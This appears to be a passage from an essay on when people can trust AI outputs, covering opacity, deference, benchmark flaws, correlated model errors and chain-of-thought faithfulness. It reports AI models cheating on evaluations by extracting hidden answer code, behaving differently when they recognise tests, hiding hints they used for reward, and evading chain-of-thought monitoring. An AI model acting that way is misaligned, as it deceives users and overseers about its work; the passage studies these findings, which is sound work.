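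The comparison with experts has an important gap, because the meteorologist's reasoning is opaque to the homeowner but not to other meteorologists, who trained her, examined her and can tell when she has made a mistake. Much of her credibility comes from their ability to follow her work. Koskinen bases her case against computational reliabilism on what happens when no one can follow the reasoning.

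Koskinen grants that the theory describes well how scientists use opaque systems. But scientists also depend on colleagues whose work they can't check, and she argues that this is reasonable only if they trust those colleagues in a moral sense. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted her, whereas a rope that breaks only disappoints the climber who relied on it. On this view, it makes sense to trust only those who can take responsibility for their actions.

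Instruments have so far fitted this account of trust because somebody understood them. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. If a system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take informed responsibility for its results, and the system can't take responsibility either. Koskinen concludes that scientists can't trust such a system and can only rely on it blindly.

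She illustrates the danger with a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed. It made image classifiers label almost any scene it was placed in as a toaster, and it is still not entirely clear why. A scientist will probably notice when a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but may miss an equally serious, more plausible-looking mistake. Responsibility also covers value judgments, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours. If a researcher sorts scans by hand, her colleagues can ask where she drew the line and why.

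Peters replies to this argument in *Living with Uncertainty* that human minds are opaque too. A scientist who classifies scans can't be sure which features influenced her, because some may have influenced her unconsciously. If opacity ruled out trust, nobody could trust any scientist. That would be absurd, so trust can't require full transparency.

Koskinen says that in science, the justification for a claim is independent of the thinking that led to it, and must be public so that others can examine it. It doesn't matter how a chemist got her idea if her colleagues can repeat the experiment. For the same reason, Koskinen sees no problem in using opaque AI to suggest hypotheses that scientists then test without it. The problem arises when the AI output is itself the evidence, because there may then be no separate justification to publish.

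Peters thinks there can be a justification for trusting an AI output. He describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques (protein deposits) in a particular region, says she has trained on thousands of such scans, and adds that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. If these reasons are good enough, developers could offer similar ones for an AI output by reporting how they trained the system and how accurate it is. Tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output, and developers can test these estimates, for example by masking the highlighted features and seeing whether the system does worse.

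Peters adds that developers can be more confident when several tools highlight the same features. As with a second oncologist, how much more confident depends on whether the tools are conditionally independent. Peters also cites work by Slack and others on attacks that fool both LIME and SHAP, so the tools may not be.

The neuroradiologist's training and accuracy are external reasons, and a developer can give equivalent ones for an AI system. The plaques are an internal reason for her colleagues, who can see them on the scan and already know how they relate to Alzheimer's. It is harder for an AI tool to provide this kind of reason. If it highlights a patch of ordinary-looking tissue, her colleagues learn which part of the scan affected the output but not why that tissue should be a sign of disease. Peters's comparison therefore works best when a system uses features that experts already understand.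 It works less well when a system outperforms the experts by using patterns none of them had noticed, which is where an opaque system has the most to offer.

The two also disagree about responsibility. Peters worries that if developers can't take responsibility for opaque systems, they have an excuse when something goes wrong. In a reply he quotes, Koskinen says that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building a tool whose workings they can't answer for. Peters holds that they are responsible for the outputs as sources of knowledge too, because they choose the training data, test and monitor the system, and can retrain it after changing or removing features that have little effect on its outputs. He would trust developers who make sure that:

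- the system is accurate;
- AI experts have verified and validated it;
- scientists in the field have helped to design and update it;
- people monitor and constrain it so that it stays reliable;
- its explanations are understandable, plausible, consistent, and faithful enough to how it works.

He admits that current methods may be far from fully meeting these conditions. He also suggests that trust comes in degrees, so AI-based research might deserve somewhat less of it than purely human research. This seems more plausible than saying that scientists either can or can't trust it, but in taking this view he concedes some of Koskinen's point.

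For the patient, the dispute mostly affects how much weight he can give his physician's endorsement. If she endorses a colleague's reading of his scan, she could have found a mistake in the reasoning. She can't check an opaque system's reasoning that way, so her endorsement may add little to the system's test results, though she can still notice when an output doesn't fit what else she knows about him.

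### Authority and deference

A user who has good reason to trust a system still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) counts a source as an epistemic authority for someone if it is in a much better position than that person to answer questions in some area and can help them answer those questions. He thinks some AI systems may qualify. Preemptionism, which Linda Zagzebski has defended for human authorities, is the view that a person should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict.

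The argument for trusting an AI output without an explanation comes from track records. Suppose a system is right about 95% of tumours and a physician about 70%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree about 32% of tumours, and the system will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If the physician always defers to the system, she will be right 95% of the time. If she follows her own opinion in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 82.5% of the time.

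Lange still thinks preemptionism is risky. Users may wrongly assume that such a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account. AI systems can also shape what people see and read, which makes it harder for people to notice that a source is unreliable. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output is left with no understanding of the case. If she does this every day, she may lose the skill to notice errors.

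He proposes instead that the user should treat the output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one. In the tumour example, a physician who disagrees with the system should be 89% confident in its answer instead of 95%. She should still act on it, so the two views differ here only in how confident she should be. They lead to different actions when the user knows something important that the system lacks. If a patient once reacted badly to a drug and his medical record doesn't mention it, a system that recommends the drug based on the record may be wrong about him, even if it is right about 95% of patients.

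Lange thinks a user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the area in which it has been validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has reasons of his own that the system plausibly did not consider. In practice this is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, especially for a novice, who has few reasons of his own to weigh. The patient can act on his bad reaction to the drug, but he probably doesn't know which kinds of patient the system's tests covered. Lange also thinks few current AI systems meet the standard for deference. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have been through rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question odd results.

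*Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) denies that an AI system can be an expert, however accurate it is, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. According to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, AI can at most hold a weak authority in certain contexts. But the paper argues that if a person successfully makes the system part of their own thinking, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority, and that questions about trust should be about the hybrid.

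This doesn't show that the patient should doubt the system's output. Max, who passes on his friend's answers to mathematical questions, isn't an expert either, but he is still worth believing. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) make a related point in reply to Boisseau's criticism of the analogy between AI and experts. They say the analogy was meant to prove only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert.

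The idea of a hybrid is still useful because it suggests asking how well physicians do *with* the system. In the tumour example, the system alone is right 95% of the time, but a physician who overrules it in half of their disagreements is right only 82.5% of the time. A patient who judged her diagnosis by the system's accuracy alone would be overconfident in it. Koskinen doubts that a scientist and an opaque system can form a trustworthy whole, since the scientist often can't tell when the system has made a mistake.

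### Goldman's signs in an AI system

Goldman's five signs of expertise (performance in argument, agreement, credentials, interests and track record) apply unevenly to AI systems. An image classifier can't argue. A language model can reply to nearly any objection, but Levy's warning about trained debaters applies, since a ready reply shows little about whether the answer is right. Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs of failure people look for in experts, such as hesitation and self-doubt. Chatbots sometimes hedge, but a user would need to know whether they hedge more often when they are wrong.

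Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI authorities. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, but the company that sells it has revenue to protect and chooses its training data and what to reward in training. If a drug manufacturer paid for a system that recommends drugs, the patient would have the same reason for suspicion as if the manufacturer had paid Baker. The sign therefore still works, as long as he looks at the developer's interests. An AI system has no equivalent of the character that Hardwig emphasised. A physician may take care because she is conscientious or because she could lose her licence, but only the people around an AI system can have such motives.

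Credentials for AI systems exist in a limited form. Ross mentions the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating AI and technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but leaves open what a successful credential would look like. A medical school's examiners can judge a student's reasoning as well as her answers. Nobody could fully examine the reasoning of an opaque system, so a certificate for it would mostly cover test results and its developers' working practices. The certificate might also become outdated if the developers replace the system with a new version under the same name.

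To test for agreement, Ross proposes building several opaque systems with different designs, training them on different data, and checking whether they reach the same decision. Developers have an advantage here over patients, who can't arrange for two oncologists to have had different teachers. But the systems have to really differ, because agreement between two copies of one model adds no more evidence than a follower repeating what his guru says in Goldman's example.

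The closest counterpart is the track record. Before any patient depends on a system's output, a hospital can test the system on thousands of old scans whose diagnoses are now known, and it can test a rival system on the same scans. Few oncologists have a record as complete. Ross worries that AI systems have too short a history, and tentatively suggests measuring it in epochs, meaning passes through the training data, instead of years. Counting epochs wouldn't give them a longer record of success, just as rereading a textbook doesn't give a student a record of treating patients. The patient needs to know how the system did on scans it had not trained on, from patients like him.

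## What tests, track records and agreement show about an AI system

Suppose the hospital tested its system on 300 old scans that were not in the system's training data, and the system read every one correctly. To apply this result to his own scan, the patient has to treat that scan as another random draw from the population that the 300 came from.

If the system fails on a share $p$ of that pile, the probability that it gets through 300 random scans without a failure is $(1-p)^{300}$. For a failure rate of 2% this is only about 0.2%, so the test makes such a high rate hard to believe. The usual convention is to report the failure rate at which the probability drops to 5%:

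$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. This means that a tester who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. The confidence level is different from the probability that this particular system fails on fewer than 1% of scans, but someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely should put that probability at about 95% too. That person should put the chance of a failure on the next scan at 1 in 302, or about 0.3%.

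Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. The limit holds only for scans like those tested. If the patient has a metal implant near the lump and only 15 of the 300 scans showed one, the failure rate for patients like him could be as high as 18%, judging from those 15 alone. The other 285 help only if implants make little difference to the system's accuracy, which he can't judge.

Jacovi and colleagues call extrinsic trust "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". They say a tester has to assume that the answer key is correct, that the test cases represent the cases the system will handle and will continue to do so over time, and that the score measures what the user cares about. The user also has to assume that the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. This is usually safe to assume for an image classifier, but less so for a language model.

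### Wrong answer keys

If a pathologist mislabelled five of the 300 scans, a system with a perfect score has repeated all five mistakes. A good system would be unlikely to do that unless it had access to the answer key.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies widely used to compare language models. Each problem describes a fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the model's fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found that 59.4% of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone to solve. Often the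 hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 kept failing them. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, but the share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

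Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. When OpenAI probed models from three companies, all of them could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Faulty tests lowered scores and earlier exposure to the answers raised them, so nobody could tell from a score of 80.9% how well a model would repair software it had never seen.

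OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited it later in 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. This can happen when tests are too lax, and human reviewers thought that 9.4% of the tasks had tests an incomplete fix could pass.

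OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But it named two of the faulty SWE-bench Verified problems and explained what was wrong with each, and the benchmark is public, so a programmer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The more independently Epoch AI reached this verdict, the more support it adds.

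### Test cases unlike the user's

Even a test with a correct answer key can mislead if its cases differ from those the system will face in use. Suppose the hospital's system correctly classifies 95% of malignant scans and 95% of benign ones, and half the scans in the test were malignant. In the test, 95% of its "malignant" outputs were right. The hospital then uses it to screen 10,000 apparently healthy people, of whom 1 in 100 has cancer. The system correctly flags 95 of the 100 people with cancer and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Its error rates are the same as before, but only 16% of its "malignant" outputs are now right because cancer is much rarer in this group.

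A model's performance can also depend on the form of the question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 open-ended ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. On the open-ended questions, no model averaged more than 0.451 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well an answer matches an expert's.

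These scales are not comparable, and a score of 0.451 doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were right. But only 5.9% of the written answers scored above 0.7. In some answers that were examined more closely, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct, and the rest were the wrong provisions or didn't exist. The written answers are the better guide for a tenant who asks a model about her lease, because she doesn't give it four options to choose from.

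The models ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of question, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean the same order). So the multiple-choice scores could help the tenant decide which model to ask, but they would make her far too confident in its answers. She would probably do worse if she chose by how directly the models answered, because models with more relevant answers tended to have less correct ones.

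The cases most like the user's are those the system handles in actual use, and Jacovi and colleagues consider them the most trustworthy sample of its general behaviour. But often nobody finds out the right answers. If the hospital does a biopsy whenever the system outputs "malignant" and sends everyone else home, it learns about the false alarms within days, but about the missed cancers only months later, when some of those patients come back, or never, if they go to another hospital. A track record compiled after half a year could therefore make the system look much more accurate than it is.

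### What the score counts

In June, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated.

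| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (those attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which suits someone who wants to give the model a week of programming work and get working software back. A security officer who wants to know what the model could break into might learn more from the cheating itself, since finding a hole in a test takes skill. The first row also depends on METR having caught the cheating. Any cheating it missed was counted as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

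METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, so it relied partly on other people's tests to interpret one test.

### Behaviour under test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research in partnership with OpenAI, reports that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, which complicates the results. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that detection and behaviour can diverge substantially.

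If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, running more of the same tests won't show how it behaves in use. 3,000 tests without a failure limit its failure rate in tests to 0.1% but give almost no evidence about its failure rate in use. The testers would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or a record of its ordinary work.

### A second model's opinion

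The tenant could ask a second model the same question and see whether it agrees. Under the formula for dependent opinions, the strength of its agreement as evidence depends on how often it would give the same answer if the first model were wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.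 Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

To see how shared errors affect a second opinion, suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors are independent, the second model is also wrong on a fifth of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on a third of those. If they share errors, suppose the second model is wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The 60% comes from the first leaderboard, and the other figures are invented. The table shows how confident the tenant should be in the first model's answer once she has seen the second's.

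| | If the models agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 98% | 46% |
| Shared errors | 92% | 42% |

If the two models agree, her confidence should rise from 80% to 98%, or to only 92% if they share errors. If they disagree, her confidence should roughly halve in either case. So it is worth asking a second model even if she knows that it makes similar mistakes, mainly for the cases in which it contradicts the first.

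Asking many models improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In the Colombian study, models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The average model was right about 75% of the time. If 15 such models made mistakes independently, a majority would be right more than 98% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, even though at least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions.

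In Manrique and colleagues' test of 15 models, the majority vote did better than 11 of them. Someone who would otherwise have picked a model at random would have gone from about 75% accuracy to 84% by using the vote. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, because the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, but that is true only for someone who knows which model is best.

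Some of the shared mistakes may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake, which could be part of the reason accurate models seem to err alike. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000, and on some of those they all chose the same answer. A faulty key would produce that pattern, but so would a common misconception. Manrique and colleagues examined the ten questions that were hardest for their models. They judged one to be flawed and another ambiguous, and two asked about a document the models had not received.

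Shared errors also affect test scores, because researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that each model they tried as a judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, since it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made the same ones. Manrique and colleagues graded the written answers with two language models, one of which was also among the 15 they were testing. Legal experts who scored a sample without knowing which model had written each answer ranked the models in much the same order. This supports the ranking more than the absolute scores.

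### Approval by an expert

Most patients will hear about an AI system from a physician who uses it and seems content with it, and will never see a test score or consult a second model. Jacovi and colleagues count this as a way of gaining extrinsic trust "by proxy". They point out that the expert may not be at risk from the system's decisions herself, and that trusting her is a matter of trust between people.

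Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied how people divide their trust between an expert and the AI system she uses. They showed 157 people an online simulation in which an academic advisor helps a student choose courses. For some participants, the advisor overlooked an invalid choice. Either she caught the mistake later by checking a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, running automatically or at her request. The final schedule was correct in every case, and no participant could check it independently.

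Participants who saw the advisor make a mistake trusted her less and were less willing to use her again. But those who saw the AI assistant catch the mistake did not trust the assistant detectably more than those who saw it catch nothing. Some increase would have been reasonable. If a good assistant catches 90% of such mistakes and a poor one 50%, seeing one catch should raise someone's confidence that the assistant is good from 50% to 64%. Only 109 participants had an AI assistant, so the study could have missed a small effect. The assistant was also right every time it intervened, so the study can't show whether people would have trusted it less after a mistake.

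If people hold the human expert responsible for the result, it matters how much evidence her approval provides. Suppose the hospital's system is right 95% of the time, and the physician approves 99% of its correct outputs and 90% of its incorrect ones. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 and raises the patient's confidence only from 95% to 95.4%. If she approved 98% of correct outputs and 40% of incorrect ones, her approval would raise his confidence to 97.9%. The patient can't observe these rates, but he can ask her how often she overrules the system. If she never has, her approval adds no evidence about his scan beyond the system's record.

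*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more demanding way of vetting AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and use the web on their own. The team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the use of the model, and further computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission. They rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

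Someone without their expertise might well have been impressed. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, fixed their own software problems and supplied code to reproduce every result. The original authors also thought well of the literature surveys. But one of them objected that an agent had tried a few ways of detecting something, failed, and concluded that it could not be detected. A novice can sometimes spot faulty logic like this, but the papers were so dense that both experts complained about the writing.

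This evidence is limited because it comes from only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already chosen their own ways of answering the same questions. A second attempt at one of the questions with a different model had similar problems, so the problems are less likely to be specific to the first model.

AI reviews, a weaker form of approval, were mixed for the same work. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight in their final reports. Another AI reviewer, which the agents consulted over fifteen rounds of revision, never recommended acceptance. Its rejections may reflect good judgment, but as Kirgis and colleagues say, a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Finding out whether its rejections are informative would require testing it on good papers.

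Acceptance by human reviewers is also less informative than it sounds. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. Another committee would have rejected about half of the papers that one committee accepted. If both committees accepted the same share of papers, these figures imply that each accepted about 25%, and that a paper accepted by one had about a 50% chance with the other. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. A reader who hears of one acceptance then can't tell whether it reflects ability or many attempts, as with the perfect score from one of a thousand guessers.

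### Who can read the results

The original authors could judge the agents' papers because they had spent months on the same questions. Judging test results often requires expertise too. For a year and a half, companies reported scores on SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of progress. Engineers had screened every problem in advance, yet at least one test still required a function name nobody had mentioned. A novice reading the scores had no realistic chance of noticing this. When novices rely on a score, they are mostly trusting the people who built the test, ran it and reported the result.

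A layperson can sometimes find out who evaluated an AI system and what constrained them. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to review and approve the text. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A reader who doesn't know what a confidence interval is can understand that note, and can reasonably give the post less weight than a report the company had no power to block.

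Other useful questions require little expertise. A layperson can ask whether the developer ran the test itself, whether the questions were on the web before the model was trained, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the result. The patient can ask how many of the 300 scans came from people with an implant like his. If nobody at the hospital knows, he has learned that the 1% limit may not apply to him.

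A user can also build up a small track record. If he asks a language model 30 questions, checks every answer and finds no mistakes, the calculation used for the 300 scans gives an upper limit of about 10% on its failure rate. That limit applies only to questions like those he could check, and he mostly wants the model for questions he can't. He can test it on some questions he can't yet answer by asking about things that will become clear later, such as whether a side effect will wear off within two weeks.

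## What an AI explanation gives a user who cannot check it

An image classifier may print a single word, but a language model will give reasons for almost any answer if asked. Suppose the patient describes his case to a language model, which recommends a daily dose and explains why. He might ask whether the explanation is faithful, meaning it correctly describes how the model reached its answer. He might also ask whether it supports the answer, and whether he can tell.

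The first two do not always occur together. In the earlier case, the liver clears half of the drug and the right dose is 105 mg. One model leaves out the liver, recommends 70 mg, and then describes exactly the steps it took. Its explanation is faithful, but the reasoning is bad. A second model copies "105 mg" from a nurse's note that came with the question. When the patient asks for reasons, it gives an unfaithful explanation that is still a sound argument, a correct calculation that includes the liver.

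As with a physician's after-the-fact rationalisation, this hardly matters to a pharmacist who can check the argument, but it does matter to the patient, who can do little more with the explanation than take it as a sign that the model worked through his case. If he learned that the second model had copied the nurse's note, he would know its answer was no more reliable than the note.

### Whether the model mentions a hint

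Because large models are opaque, researchers can't directly compare an explanation with the model's actual reasoning. They can, however, plant an influence and see whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
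3. Count the hint as an influence if the model's answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. In those cases, check whether the chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before its answer) acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers in which it does. The third step will also catch a few answers that changed by chance.

Young took the method from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues found that when hints had influenced the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

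At such rates, a user learns little when the chain of thought doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a tenant asks a model about her lease and mentions what her landlord thinks. In 30% of such cases, suppose the model simply goes along with the opinion mentioned, and its chain of thought shows this in a quarter of those. If she finds no sign of it in the chain of thought, the probability that the model went along with her landlord falls only from 30% to 24%. If the chain of thought showed it in 90% of those cases, the probability would fall to 4%.

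Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for correct answers made its chain of thought more faithful at first, but according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the improvement soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

Young's own results are more encouraging. He gave 498 questions to 12 models with publicly available weights, and hints changed their answers 10,276 times. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones. But the figures depend heavily on how acknowledgment is judged, as the table shows for two methods.

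| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by the stricter method | Acknowledged, by the looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data file lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

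For the stricter method, Young asked a language model whether the chain of thought *depended* on the hint. The looser method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours C and that it will work out the answer itself, then reaches C by a doubtful argument. The looser method would count that as faithful, but the stricter one might not. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), argues that the faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model.

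DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader, and that the model may have changed between the tests. So neither 25% nor 39% should be treated as the rate at which language models in general disclose what influenced them.

Under the stricter method, models were least likely to acknowledge hints from their own earlier answers or experts' opinions, which are probably the hints that ordinary users supply most often. Young tested only hints that pointed to wrong answers, but he cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A user who sees a model acknowledge a bad suggestion therefore shouldn't assume that it would also acknowledge a good one.

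Many users never read the chain of thought. Young found keywords related to the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though a final answer might omit the hint merely because the answer is short. Either way, a tenant who reads only such an answer won't learn that the model relied on her landlord's opinion.

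Unfaithful explanations also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research by Arcuschin and others in which a model might answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" At least one of the two explanations must then argue for something false. A user can check for this by asking both questions, without knowing anything about X or Y, but a model that answers consistently might still be wrong.

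### When a chain of thought is informative

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so putting it into a few sentences means leaving things out. When they applied other measures of faithfulness to chains of thought that the hint test had flagged, many passed, including more than half for some models.

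A physician's explanation is incomplete in the same way, and nobody would call her dishonest for not listing everything that influenced her. But what she leaves out matters. If she chose a drug because a salesman had recommended it, a patient would want to know that more than a complete account of her thinking. Zaman and Srivastava therefore have a good reply to anyone who says chains of thought are useless as explanations, but a weaker one to a user who wants to know whether the model just repeated a suggestion.

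They also found that models mention hints much more often when given more computation, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Running a model many times can reveal an influence that any single chain of thought would probably leave out. If each run had an independent 25% chance of mentioning the hint, eight runs would have a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once. Real runs probably aren't independent, since a model that leaves out a hint once may tend to leave it out again.

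Chains of thought also seem to be more informative about hard problems. A model can use a hint that names the answer without writing anything down, but it may need the chain of thought to keep track of its work when a problem takes many intermediate steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. In one of them, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad and presents experiments suggesting that it might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model.

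By contrast, a model may settle on an easy answer early and then keep writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Boppana and others that calls such reasoning "performative". *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes evidence that answers often don't depend on the content of the chain of thought, even when it is long and plausible, though they depend on it more when problems need more computation. So a user can't tell from an explanation's length or plausibility whether the model used it to find the answer.

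Chains of thought may be becoming less useful even to developers, who have more experience than users in reading them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its misbehaviour is harder to detect from its chain of thought. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. The overview also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol overall, so the finding doesn't show that Astra's everyday explanations are misleading. But it is evidence against the hope that chains of thought will become more revealing as models improve. OpenAI has no obvious interest in exaggerating this weakness, which is an external reason to believe the report.

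### How explanations affect users

Even a faithful explanation may not help the patient decide whether to believe the answer. The experiments on human explanations showed that laypeople can be satisfied by material that explains nothing, and AI explanations have similar effects.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers that language models gave to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the explanations the models normally give. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to come with a long explanation, the explanation's length should not change the user's confidence.

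However, Steyvers and colleagues made explanations more useful by changing their wording to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. People's estimates then came closer to the models' accuracy, and they got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This worked because the models' confidence was related to whether they were right, so someone who lowers their estimate after reading "I'm not sure" has gained external justification.

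In that experiment, people often had little to compare the explanation with. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), gave participants CVs to compare with an AI system's ratings of job applicants. They asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a post as an insurance and finance clerk, showing them each applicant's CV and the AI's rating. Three of the AI's ratings were accurate, judged by the average opinion of six graduate students, and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the AI's rating.

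The charts for the inaccurate ratings contained visible mistakes. One showed an applicant's grade as a strong point against him, although his CV showed that it was above average. People who saw charts stayed closer to the inaccurate ratings than people who didn't, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected such mistakes to help people notice that the rating was wrong. The charts made little difference when the ratings were accurate.

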